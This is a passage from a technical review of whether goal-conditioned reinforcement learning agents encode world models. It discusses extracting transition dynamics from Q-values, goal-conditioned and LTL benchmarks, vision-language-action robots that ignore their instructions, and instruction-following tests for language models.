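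| Environment | Sufficient goals | Main proviso |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | One | No two states may have the same landing value |
| Finite, at most *N* outcomes for each action | *N* − 1 if the investigator knows which outcomes are possible, otherwise 2*N* − 1 | Holds for almost all reward functions, but not necessarily for reach goals |
| Finite, any randomness | As many as there are states | The reward functions must be independent of each other, and rare exceptions remain |
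| Continuous, deterministic | Reach goals covering the whole space and a margin around it, or a large enough finite number of smooth goals | The reach goals must end the episode on arrival |
| Continuous, random | Reach goals covering the same area, or smooth goals filling some region | The agent must follow the same policy for every goal |

In a deterministic environment, the Q-value of an action equals the landing value of the one state it leads to. If all landing values differ, the investigator can identify that state by finding the landing value that matches the Q-value. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already rearranged the Bellman equation to infer an environment's dynamics from a fully trained value function. Letcher and colleagues object that this method works only in deterministic environments and depends on an assumption about the value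 function that rarely holds.

Almost any reward function makes all the landing values different, but the usual reward for reaching a single target often doesn't, as the maze shows. Adding a small random amount to the reward in each state removes the ties. The Q-values must also be accurate enough to tell close landing values apart. According to the proof, their error must be below Δ/[2(1 + γ*m*)], where Δ is the smallest gap between landing values and *m* is the number of actions. (The printed theorem multiplies by the bracket instead of dividing.) With four actions and γ = 0.99, the limit is about a tenth of the smallest gap.

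For random environments, one reach goal for every state is nearly always enough to determine P. Letcher and colleagues construct an exception with three states, in which the equations determine P at every discount factor γ except 1/√2. Discounting is essential because without it, every state in an environment that allows endless retries has a value of 1 for every reach goal, and the Q-values carry no information.

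Varying the policy and discount factor can't generally replace varying the goal. Suppose an action leads to one of three states where the agent then stays forever, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step. Each state has probability 0.3, and the agent stays put with probability 0.1. Changing the three probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 would leave the average reward at 0.9 and every Q-value unchanged, for every policy and every γ. In the corridor, an investigator could narrow down *p* by varying γ, but Letcher and colleagues prove that for any single reward function on four or more states, some environments remain indistinguishable.

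### Four rooms with different kinds of randomness

Letcher and colleagues first tested these conditions in FourRooms, a standard grid of four connected rooms with 68 open cells and four directions of movement. They trained a neural network with a variant of Q-learning, using ten random seeds for each setting. After extracting a model, they used it to plan for two new tasks, including reaching a cell while avoiding an unsafe one, and compared the results with the best possible policy in the real environment.

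In the deterministic version, a single goal was enough to recover every transition exactly, and the plans were optimal. But that goal specified more than a destination. It also included a separate random penalty between 0 and 1 for each cell, so a cell's value could almost serve as its label.

The second version has wind, so a move goes in the intended direction half the time and to each side a quarter of the time. One ordinary reach goal wasn't enough, but four brought the plans to within about 1 per cent of the best return. The researchers had told the extraction program that a move could end only in the current cell or one of its four neighbours. That leaves five possible outcomes, for which the theory requires four goals. Without this hint, it would require five goals, because the wind allows only three outcomes. The hint saves only one goal in theory, but nobody has tested how much it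 helped in practice.

In the third version, four cells teleport the agent to a random place in the opposite room. The plans came within about 0.1 per cent of the best return with 20 goals, far fewer than the 68 the general theorem requires. This is less surprising because all the other moves are deterministic, which makes most of the environment easy to recover. Also, one of the two new tasks treats the teleporting cells as unsafe, so a good plan avoids them and depends little on where they lead.

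FourRooms is the clearest test so far of how the number of training goals affects the recovered model. In the deterministic version, training on three or five goals instead of one made no difference, but extra goals helped when outcomes were random.

### An arm and a car

Reacher is the simulated two-jointed arm introduced earlier. Its state consists of two joint angles, which determine the fingertip's position, and two angular velocities. The four training goals were positions one unit from the arm's base. When the fingertip came within 0.2 units of the target, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended.

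The agents' Q-values were rather poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This is probably because training and extraction rely on the same relation between neighbouring states. Training adjusts Q(*s*, *a*) towards the landing value of the state that came next, and P-learning looks for a next state whose landing value matches Q(*s*, *a*). If all the Q-values are too high by the same amount, the resulting mismatch is only 1 per cent of that amount when γ = 0.99.

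Planning inside the extracted model was close to optimal for reaching a target velocity, stretching the arm twice as far as any training goal, and reaching a particular pair of joint angles. The velocity result is remarkable because the target was 2 in both joints, while the researchers had fitted the model only at states with velocities between −1 and 1. Position goals can carry information about velocity because how soon the fingertip arrives depends on how the arm is already moving.

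Letcher and colleagues also trained agents in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They recovered a model from an agent trained on four position goals, and it was good enough to plan for three new tasks: reaching a given speed, reaching the hilltop without exceeding a speed limit, and taking the shortest path to either of two positions. They then trained a second agent on four velocity goals instead. The models from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

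This suggests that quite different goals can lead to the same knowledge. But the two models are wrong in the same way, probably because of something the agents have in common, such as the extraction procedure. Some of the models' agreement may have the same cause.

The MountainCar model's error of 0.0067 is also hard to interpret on its own, because the experiments don't include a comparison with a model that predicts no movement. The car's position changes by at most 0.07 in one step, while the track is 1.8 units long. If the researchers normalised the error by the spread of positions, such a model would have an error of about 0.006. The planning results are better evidence, because a model that predicts no movement can't be used to plan a route.

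### Do better agents have better models?

Letcher and colleagues tested whether more successful agents contain more accurate models by training networks of 42 sizes on Reacher, with one to six layers, 32 to 2,048 units per layer, and ten seeds for each size. They ranked the sizes by the agents' average return and by the error of the extracted models. The rank correlation was −0.98, so the more successful agents almost always had the more accurate models. Return also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the success of plans for new goals.

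All these agents trained on the same four goals in the same environment. The correlation therefore shows what happens as networks become more capable, but it can't show whether more varied goals lead to better models. Network size may also improve return and model accuracy without either causing the other.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that high reward on a task did not imply accurate predictions. It examined a large agent trained jointly on 30 simulated control tasks, with an explicit learned model that predicts the agent's internal representation of future states. The predictions stayed accurate over long periods for simple systems such as a pendulum, but went wrong within a few prediction steps for walking and hopping bodies. This doesn't contradict the Reacher result, which compares networks on a single task and measures one-step predictions. But it means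 that comparing an agent's scores on two tasks doesn't show which part of the environment it models better.

### Why so few goals were enough

A few goals can be enough to recover a model when few numbers are unknown. In Reacher, each action leads to a single next state, described by four numbers. Four goals give four equations, which generally narrow the next state down to a few isolated possibilities. MountainCar has four equations for two unknown numbers. The theorems require more goals because they must rule out every other solution in every environment of the given kind. In practice, the extraction program could start by assuming that the next state is close to the current one, which makes a distant false solution unlikely.

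The recovery also depended on the investigators being able to read the Q-values, because the Q-values for one goal contain the whole map. The deterministic version of FourRooms has 68 cells and 272 combinations of cell and move. An observer who knows nothing about the layout may need up to 1,656 bits to identify where they all lead. The agent's chosen moves for one goal provide at most two bits per cell, or 136 bits in total. An observer who saw only the choices would therefore need at least 13 goals to be sure of the whole map, and probably many more, since choices for different goals overlap.

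An agent trained on a few goals can therefore have an accurate model that its choices for those goals don't reveal. This helps researchers who can inspect the agent and know its reward functions, but not those who can only watch what it does. Letcher and colleagues did not try to recover a model from the same agents' choices. Their method also doesn't cover agents that learn a policy without Q-values, or agents that can't see the full state.

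Training may also have covered more goals than the official number. Letcher and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, which relabels past experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. For Reacher, they list the common form, in which the new goal is a state the agent reached later in the same episode. Unless they limited the new goals to the four target positions, the network also learned about many other positions.

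The agents also gathered unusually varied experience. They acted entirely at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions did not fall to a tenth until halfway through, so they saw the results of many actions that were useless for their goals. An agent that learned only from competent attempts at the same four goals would have had much less information about its environment.

### When the data come from a single goal

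Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show what can go wrong with such data. They trained explicit world models on recordings of experts performing one task in each of four environments, then tested the models on eight new tasks in the same environments. In one environment, the expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and a new task is to move around without touching the block. Each new task combines individually familiar positions and actions in ways that are rare in the recordings.

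The failure they describe could occur in the corridor if an expert always moves right from position 1. A model trained on recordings of the expert can predict the next position correctly while ignoring the action, because the action never varies there. Given a left move, the model may still predict position 2. Nam and colleagues looked for this failure by changing the action in the model's input and measuring how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed less where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour.

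Some of the models worked from images, so their errors might have come from misreading unfamiliar scenes. Nam and colleagues therefore also trained models on the true states. These models could still plan well for new tasks that involved only free movement. On tasks that required contact with objects, their planning got worse, and their prediction errors often rose ten to a thousand times.

*AnyGoal* doesn't measure how training goals affect the model an agent acquires, because each model learns from one task per environment, only the test goals change, and the world model is explicit from the start. But it shows that a goal's effect on the data can matter as much as the equation the goal contributes. In FourRooms, adding a training goal may have changed both, because the agents explored while pursuing their goals. To separate the two effects, researchers could give every agent the same recorded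 experience and vary only the goals for which it learns Q-values.

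## The goals used to train goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents

Researchers usually train goal-conditioned agents on destinations, because a program can generate destinations without limit and check whether the agent has arrived. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduces JaxGCRL, a set of eight simulated environments for comparing such agents. At the start of each episode, JaxGCRL draws a goal from a fixed distribution. For a two-jointed arm, the goal is a point in a disc around the arm. For a four-legged robot called Ant, it is a point on a circle around the start or, in a maze, a position from a list. A two-legged runner has only two possible goals, one on each side of its start.

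These are all reach goals with a depth of 1. The success rate counts an episode as a success if the agent reaches the goal at least once, so speed matters only because the episode has a time limit. A second measure, the time the agent spends near the goal, rewards arriving early.

Letcher and colleagues' guarantees for continuous environments require goals sampled from a broad region, and they cite JaxGCRL as a benchmark that samples goals this way. Most of its goal sets are narrower, however. Some contain only two places or the points on a circle, and a target position doesn't specify joint angles or speeds, which are also part of the state. The guarantees therefore don't strictly apply to these goal sets, although Letcher and colleagues recovered a good model of an arm from only four target positions.

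Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits only goals that a single state can express. An either-or goal about ten trials doesn't qualify, because it depends on a series of outcomes.

### Goals the agent has already reached

An untrained robot rarely reaches a random destination, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Researchers deal with this by relabelling past attempts, a method called hindsight experience replay, which Letcher and colleagues also used. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trace the idea to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993, and it became widely known after a 2017 paper by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues.

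The most successful algorithm in the JaxGCRL experiments, contrastive reinforcement learning, takes all the goals for its updates from the agent's experience. It picks a state and action from a recorded trajectory, then uses a later state from the same trajectory as the goal. A network learns to distinguish states that followed the action from states in other trajectories. Its output estimates how likely the agent is to be in the goal state at some future moment, with earlier moments counting for more. This estimate is already a prediction about the environment, though it also depends on the agent's current behavior.

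Relabelling produces many goals from little evidence. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 499,500 pairs of an earlier step and a later state, and each pair can serve as a training example, but the agent has seen the outcomes of only 1,000 actions.

The current policy also determines which goals can occur. If the corridor robot starts in the middle and always moves right, it goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, so relabelling can create goals only at those three positions. Every recorded step is a right move, so the robot gathers plenty of evidence about *p*, the success rate of right moves, but none about *q*, the success rate of left moves. Random moves or destinations on the left would help, but at first most relabelled goals would still lie close to where the robot already goes.

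### From any state to any other

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) sets a broader objective, to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. A goal specifies the complete state, and the agent learns from fixed recordings without acting in the environment. Park and colleagues argue that achieving this objective requires a "deep, complete understanding of the underlying world and dataset".

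Their puzzle environment gives the best support for this view. A robot arm presses buttons in a grid, and each press switches the colour of that button and its neighbours. The largest grid has 24 buttons and up to 16,777,216 patterns, any of which could be the goal. Pressing buttons at random would almost never produce the right pattern before the episode ends, so an agent that could reliably make any pattern would have to encode a great deal about what each button does. The agents were far from this reliable. The best of six algorithms succeeded 95 per cent of the time on a grid of nine buttons, but only 14 per cent on a grid of 20.

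In most OGBench tasks, actions have deterministic outcomes. The exceptions are mazes with teleporters and a drawing task with unpredictable materials. In the mazes, entering a black hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. The agent must weigh this risky shortcut against a longer walk, so we can infer something about the odds from its choice. But the odds never change, so each combination of start and destination provides only one comparison.

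Agents that seem to navigate well can also fail when outcomes are random. An algorithm called QRL, which treats travel times as distances, guided a simulated point through a large ordinary maze 86 per cent of the time, but through a maze of the same size with teleporters only 4 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues note that such methods assume deterministic outcomes and tend to be too optimistic when outcomes are random.

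The benchmark's scores are weaker evidence than its objective suggests. Each score is the mean success rate over five pairs of start and goal, so an agent can score 80 per cent while always failing on one of the five. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent took the fewest steps.

A result on OGBench may not concern a goal-conditioned agent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses the benchmark's single-task version, which fixes one goal per task and relabels the recordings with rewards for that goal. The standard set has 50 tasks, with five goals in each of ten environments.

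### Agents that follow logical formulas

Some agents accept goals that look much more like those in the 2025 proof. Richens and colleagues write their goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing what must happen over time. They cite several reinforcement learning agents that take instructions in LTL. One of these, from Jackermeier and Abate's *DeepLTL* (2024), can take an instruction such as "reach *b* without touching *a*, then reach *c*".

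DeepLTL trains on random sequences rather than whole formulas. Each step in a sequence has a set of things to reach and a set of things to avoid. When the agent later receives a formula, a program lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and the agent follows the one with the highest value under its value function. The network that chooses the moves therefore works with one sequence at a time, and the agent uses the value function to choose between the alternatives that any "or" in the formula allows.

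One of the test environments, LetterWorld, is a grid of 49 squares in which each of 12 letters appears twice. The program rearranges the letters in every episode, and the agent sees the whole grid. Training begins with single-step sequences. When the agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time on average, the program introduces larger sets of letters to reach and avoid, then sequences of two steps, and finally sequences of three. In the last stage, each step has one or two letters to reach and up to three to avoid. If the two sets don't overlap, there are 14,400 possible steps and about three trillion possible three-step sequences.

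This kind of curriculum would work badly for the proof's either-or goals. When *p* is 0.3, even a perfect agent wins only about 89 per cent of the ten bets on average, because the outcomes are random. A training program that required a 95 per cent success rate before moving on would never get past these goals.

### Longer and unfamiliar formulas

DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86 to 100 per cent on 16 complex formulas across three environments. In LetterWorld, the agent visited 12 letters in a given order 98 per cent of the time, although it had trained on at most three steps. With six letters to reach and another to avoid at each step, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. It also satisfied a formula that involved 11 letters and required an automaton (the program that tracks progress) with 656 states 98 per cent of the time. But when it had to avoid five letters while reaching a sixth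 and then go on to a seventh, its success rate was only 82 per cent. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that a formula's difficulty depends mainly on the environment.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduced StructLTL, a successor to DeepLTL. StructLTL agents trained on sequences of at most two steps still had high success rates on sequences of up to 12. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers trained agents on combinations of at most two conditions, such as being in a certain region while carrying a crate, then tested them on combinations of three. On six such tasks, StructLTL succeeded 77 to 97 per cent of the time, and DeepLTL 4 to 78 per cent.

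This is impressive generalisation over instructions, but much of it may come from repeating one skill. An agent that reaches each letter 99.8 per cent of the time will complete a list of 12 about 98 per cent of the time. To complete a longer list, the agent must be more reliable at each step, but it may not need to know anything new about the environment.

The clearest evidence for this comes from GenZ-LTL, an agent introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025). A hand-written filter removes everything from its observations except what it needs for the current sub-goal. In LetterWorld, for example, the filtered observations show which squares to reach and which to avoid, but not the letters themselves. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) compared six agents on the same sets of formulas. With its filter, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 99 per cent of attempts in LetterWorld and on almost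 all attempts in two continuous environments, although its policy received no information about the formula beyond the current sub-goal. These formulas are therefore strongly correlated goals, because the ability to reach one thing while avoiding others is enough for nearly all of them.

A complete model of how moves work in LetterWorld would also need only a few rules, however many trillions of sequences the agent has practised. Each of the four moves shifts the agent by one square, and an agent that leaves the grid reappears on the opposite side. The letters move between episodes, but their positions are part of the state that the agent sees.

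### What the formulas can't express

The proof's goals specify both states and actions, for example "be at position 0 and move right". In DeepLTL and its successors, the basic conditions describe only states, such as being in a red zone, so no formula can require the agent to take a particular action in a particular state.

A designer could add conditions for actions, but agents learn less well as the number of conditions grows. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in the *Jaxolotl* comparison with a simulated robot arm that had to visit coloured zones. They added colours during training but kept the test formulas the same, and every agent without a hand-written filter got worse. Of these agents, StructLTL performed best with up to nine colours, but its success rate dropped sharply beyond that. The environment in the 2025 experiment had 100 combinations of state and action, and the proof's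 goals must be able to refer to each of them.

*PlatoLTL* (2026) reduces this problem by building conditions from a few templates with adjustable parameters. This might allow finely graded goals, which the proof also needs. But the parameters describe a property of the current state, whereas the proof varies the number of successes over many trials.

### Choices that can't be undone

The *Jaxolotl* comparison includes one test very close to an either-or goal. The agent's first move puts it on one of two one-way conveyor belts, which lead to different rooms. It must pass a series of points that lie along both belts, then reach a final target in only one of the rooms. An agent that always picks the same belt succeeds half the time.

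GenZ-LTL and the older agent GCRL-LTL did exactly that well whenever the task had more than one sub-goal, because their policies respond only to the next sub-goal, which they can reach by either belt. Most of the other agents maintained high success rates with up to 32 sub-goals. These agents' first move shows that they have learned which belt leads to which room, but it shows the same thing whether the task has two sub-goals or 32, so the extra depth adds no information about the environment.

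Jackermeier and colleagues also used a continuous environment in which entering a purple zone makes every green zone disappear for the rest of the episode. Agents that plan ahead should avoid purple when they need green later. StructLTL succeeded on 92.7 per cent of attempts and DeepLTL on 83.6 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for GenZ-LTL. SemLTL received the full task but succeeded on only 67.5 per cent. An agent given a goal that depends on a fact about the environment may therefore not learn or use that fact.

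These tasks don't fit Theorem 1 exactly, because the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other. But they show how an irreversible choice can reveal information without an artificial bet. An agent that enters purple when it doesn't need green, but avoids purple when it does need green, has encoded what happens to the green zones.

A safety test for DeepLTL uses a formula with two options, but it is less informative about the environment. The agent had to reach either a green or a yellow zone without touching blue, then continue to a magenta zone. In the layout used for the test, yellow was the safer option. DeepLTL succeeded 79.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for GCRL-LTL. But DeepLTL's sensors detect the zones around it, so its choice shows that it can judge the routes in front of it, not that it has learned a hidden probability.

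### Tasks that change the rules

Other training systems generate rules as well as goals. Jackermeier and colleagues mention XLand-MiniGrid, which Nikulin and colleagues published in 2024. Such collections may be the broadest, but some of their variety comes from the rules rather than the goals. If a new rule changes what an action does, it changes the transition probabilities. An agent that copes with many sets of such rules is closer to the 2024 theorem, which varies the environment, than to the 2025 theorem, which assumes a fixed one. Researchers would have to hold the rules constant to find out what the goals alone contribute.

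### The goal sets compared

The table compares these goal sets with the goals in the 2025 proof. "Unknown" means that the published description doesn't settle the point.

| Goal set | Form of the goals | Depth | Choices between incompatible outcomes | Repeated trials of one transition | Random outcomes of actions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 proof | Alternative sequences of states and actions | 21 for ten trials | In every goal | Yes | Allowed | Worst case |
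| JaxGCRL | Target positions | 1 | In one environment, where pushing a box the wrong way blocks the route | No | Unknown | Average |
| OGBench | Complete target states | 1 | Risky shortcuts in the teleporter mazes | No | In the teleporter mazes and the drawing task | Average over five goals |
| DeepLTL | Things to reach and avoid, in order | Up to 3 in training, 12 in tests | Some test formulas offer alternatives | No | Unknown, though layouts are random | Average for each formula |
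| StructLTL | Combinations of conditions, in order | Up to 2 in training, 12 in tests | Purple zones that remove green ones | No | Unknown, though layouts are random | Average for each formula |
| *Jaxolotl* | Logical formulas | Up to 32 in the conveyor test | Conveyor belts and purple zones | No | Unknown, though layouts are random | Average over formulas, with a score for each |

None of the training sets contains the proof's bets on repeated trials, and all the benchmarks use averages. Jackermeier and colleagues chose the mean for *Jaxolotl* instead of the median so that very poor results on hard formulas would still count, but a mean doesn't limit the failure rate on every possible goal. The agents could still satisfy an average-case condition, but the existing average-case theorem for visible states requires a low failure rate on the original bets, which nobody gave these agents.

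### When simpler goals could be enough

The proof needs long goals to distinguish one probability from another. If an investigator knows that an environment is deterministic, one trial is enough, because every transition probability is 0 or 1. The investigator can have the agent bet on whether moving right from position 0 leads to position 1. One bet always wins and the other always loses, so an agent with any failure rate below 1 must choose correctly. Such a goal has a depth of only 3 and a width of 2, and 50 of them would reveal the whole map of a deterministic corridor. The conveyor test works in almost the same way.

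An agent's choices reveal less about its environment when its goals are ordinary destinations, even if it always takes the fastest route. Consider a deterministic corridor with a wall at each end, where the robot no longer returns to the middle when it moves outward. The fastest policy is to move right when the target is to the right and left when it is to the left. If a right move from position 0 instead jumps to position 2, the robot should still move right to reach position 1, then come back after overshooting. The same policy is fastest for every start and target in both corridors, so an observer who sees only the robot's choices can't tell where a right move from position 0 leads.

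The agent's values do distinguish the two corridors, because getting from 0 to 1 takes one step in the first and two in the second. Several of the algorithms tested on JaxGCRL and OGBench learn Q-values, so a method like that of Letcher and colleagues might recover much more from those values than from the agents' choices. DeepLTL and StructLTL learn only the value of a state for a given sequence. This is equivalent to the Q-value of the move the agent would choose, but it gives no direct information about the moves the agent rejects.

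In a random environment, rewarding speed could also make ordinary goals informative. DeepLTL discounts rewards by a factor of 0.94 per step in LetterWorld. Suppose a gust of wind on one square of the shortest route blew the agent onto a forbidden letter with probability *x*, and the agent could avoid the gust by taking a detour. If only discounted success counts, a detour of two extra steps is worthwhile when *x* is above about 0.12. The cutoff is about 0.22 for four extra steps and about 0.31 for six. If an optimal agent accepts the two-step detour but refuses the four-step one, *x* must be between about 0.12 and 0.22. Because LetterWorld rearranges the letters in every episode, detours of different lengths would arise naturally, and the agent's choices would narrow down *x*.

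## Instructions and prompts as goal families

DeepLTL's formulas can't require a particular action or count successes over many trials, but an ordinary sentence can do both. Someone could tell the corridor robot, "Either start with a right move and then have at most three of ten right moves from the middle succeed, or start with a left move and then have four or more succeed." This sentence replaces a list of 1,024 patterns, and it would be just as short for 112 trials.

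Richens and colleagues include instruction following in their class of goals, and people can express any goal in that class in words. But a system that accepts any sentence may be competent at only a few of those goals.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Richens and colleagues count these models among the model-free agents that can handle many tasks. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the leading models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

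Robots can get such scores without following instructions. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that LIBERO usually assigns only one task to each tabletop layout, so a robot can memorise what to do for each one. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three models with the instruction deleted. The table gives the models' success rates in per cent.

| Model | All of LIBERO, with instructions | Spatial tasks, without | Object tasks, without | Goal tasks, without | Long tasks, without |
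|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

The ten Goal tasks have the same layout, so only the instruction distinguishes them. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and two of the models succeeded at almost exactly that rate.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test and reported that OpenVLA-OFT got much worse only on the long tasks. A third experiment, in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), supports the table instead. It replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of π0 still succeeded on 96.2 per cent of the Object tasks, but on only 5.4 per cent of the Goal tasks. Its average was 62.5 per cent, so the ordinary π0's low scores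 may be partly because an empty instruction is unusual.

When the image determines the task, the robot's behaviour amounts to a single policy that maps images to movements. An observer then learns at most one choice of action for each state, even if the training data contain thousands of different instructions.

### New tasks in a familiar scene

Hou and Zhao kept the LIBERO layouts and wrote 59 new tasks for the objects already on the table. They checked in the simulator that each task was physically possible, then ran π0.5 on each one 20 times. It succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time on the 40 original tasks and 21.4 per cent on the new ones. When the new instruction changed only the destination, for example from a plate to the stove, π0.5 failed all 260 attempts.

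Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks and recorded what the robots did instead of the new task when they failed to do it. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2 per cent of the time and the old training task 60.9 per cent of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4 and 78.6 per cent.

These failures don't all come from a lack of physical skill. In one set of scenes, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up there. With the same instructions, the average success rate of the three models rose from 20 to 40 per cent. They also compared the movements a model produces with and without an instruction, and exaggerated the difference. This raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent without further training, and to 21.7 per cent when a separately trained network supplied the no-instruction movement. So the instruction affects what the robot does, but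 often too weakly to override what it learned to do in that scene.

Sequences of tasks also cause problems. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) describes a model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given one instruction to do both. DeepLTL's agents could handle long sequences, but they trained on randomly drawn sequences, so they could not guess the goal from the layout.

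In the theorem's terms, π0.5 has a failure rate close to 1 on the tasks with a changed destination. These are simple reach goals with a depth of 1, so researchers can show that the robot exceeds a small worst-case limit on failure without using bets on ten trials. The robot may still have a good model of how bowls and stoves behave, since it fails by disregarding the request.

### Rewording a goal is a weak test

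Fei and colleagues also rewrote LIBERO's instructions without changing the tasks. Success fell by about 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest fall among seven kinds of change. Changing the camera angle or the robot's starting position reduced success far more. But a robot that ignores its instructions would also do well when they are reworded, so this result isn't evidence that the robots understood them. Zhou and colleagues found that a robot made almost the same movements when its instruction was replaced with "fdsgfdsgsd".

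Newer models score better on the same test. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scores 84.6 per cent across all seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model, ABot-M0, succeeded on 83.9 per cent of the reworded instructions, but warns that this doesn't demonstrate understanding of all variations in language. In Hou and Zhao's tests, π0.5 never changed its destination, so a model can score well on reworded instructions and still fail to respond to new goals.

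A more direct check is to measure how well the scene predicts the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) trains a program to guess the instruction from one image and calculates the uncertainty that remains, called the conditional entropy. This is zero if each layout has only one task, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten tasks are equally likely in each layout. Many robot datasets could have a long list of instructions and still score close to zero, and training on such data does little to make an agent use its goal.

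The lists are often repetitive. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, audited several widely used collections and found that many rely on template-like commands. Hou and Zhao cite the audit's figure that fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions are unique.

### Teaching robots more instructions

One remedy is to add new wordings. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026), a vision-language model looks at the first image of a recording and writes several alternatives to the recording's instruction. This may make a robot less sensitive to phrasing. But "put the bowl on the plate" and "place the dish by the cup onto the plate" can describe the same goal, and then the second wording adds no constraint on the environment.

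Hou and Zhao added new goals instead, by training π0.5 on demonstrations of some of their tasks. With one new task, success rose from 3.75 to 90 per cent. With five new tasks and one original, success on the new ones rose from 0 to 28 per cent, but it reached only 4 per cent when they mixed the same five tasks with all 40 originals. Training on 16 new tasks alone reduced success on them from 26.2 to 6.2 per cent, and adding the originals raised it to 27.5 per cent.

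Hou and Zhao's experiment is too small to support their conclusion that these models face a fundamental difficulty with varied instructions. They adjusted a limited set of extra parameters on one graphics card and tested each task five or ten times. The experiment does show that training on more varied goals doesn't automatically make a model competent at them, which matters for any argument that the theorem applies to a model because its training set is broad.

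Even an obedient robot would mostly show which arrangements of objects it can bring about, since nearly all these instructions specify an end state. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called LAGO to turn a sentence into a series of predicted future states, which it then tries to reach. LAGO learns what actions do from separate recordings of actions and their results, so it would have the same information about the environment's dynamics if it were given fewer instructions.

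### Rules for written answers

Language models follow a much wider range of instructions than robots do, so the more relevant question is whether their skill extends to unfamiliar ones. A common test, IFEval, adds rules to a request, such as a maximum number of sentences. The rules come from 25 templates, and a short program can check whether a response follows them. By 2025, many models scored above 80 per cent.

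*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which combines 58 new templates with requests from real users. One of its rules is to write two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50 per cent. Those models are several generations old, so the scores don't describe current systems. The gap between the two tests still shows that a high score on familiar instructions can overstate competence at a broader family of instructions.

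Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning on IFEval's templates and 29 new ones, all different from those in IFBench. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench. It improved in every category they report, including from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent on rules about words. Training on up to five or six rules at a time worked better than training on fewer, although the tests never combine more than three.

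*VerIF* (2025) trained a model on five kinds of rule, and the model improved clearly on most kinds of rule in IFEval, including some that were absent from training. This is further evidence that such training can teach a system a general skill of following instructions, in addition to habits for particular ones.

But some additions helped little. When Pyatkin and colleagues left out the rules about upper and lower case, or the rules about format, IFEval scores barely changed. Leaving out rules about length or keywords lowered scores more. One possible explanation is that the goals are correlated, so the remaining rules may have taught the same skills. A simpler explanation is that the model had less to learn about case and format, since it scored 82.9 and 94.2 per cent on them before this training.

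Another of their experiments is relevant to the thresholds in the 2025 proof. They trained a model on one range of numbers and tested it on another, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the test range, while a model trained on a wider range did as well or better. A system that bets well on "at most 30 successes" may likewise do worse on "at most 3", so an investigator who finds a system competent at a few thresholds shouldn't assume it is competent at the rest.

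The instruction "at most three sentences" is a very different goal from "at most three successes" because the model decides how many sentences to write. In this setting, its action is to write the next word, and the next state is the same text with that word added. Every transition probability is therefore 0 or 1, and the rule for calculating it is the same whatever the user asks. To follow the instruction, the model has to plan, count and understand the request, all of which can be difficult, but it doesn't have to estimate the odds of any event outside its control. Even if an agent perfectly followed every possible rule for such answers, its success would reveal only the transition rule, which is that the chosen word is added to the text.

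### Agents that act through text

The odds of outside events matter once a language model can search a website or run commands. Reinforcement learning teaches such an agent which actions lead to reward, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* that it provides little direct training on what the actions do. Their proposed method, PaW, still trains the network to repeat actions that led to success. It also uses the same training episodes to teach the network to predict the text that the environment returned after an action.

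The tests of PaW used ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks such as cleaning or heating an object. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with standard reinforcement learning, succeeded between 46.3 and 86.5 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task. PaW raised the average success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent, and the rate on tasks involving two objects from 47.8 to 69.6 per cent.

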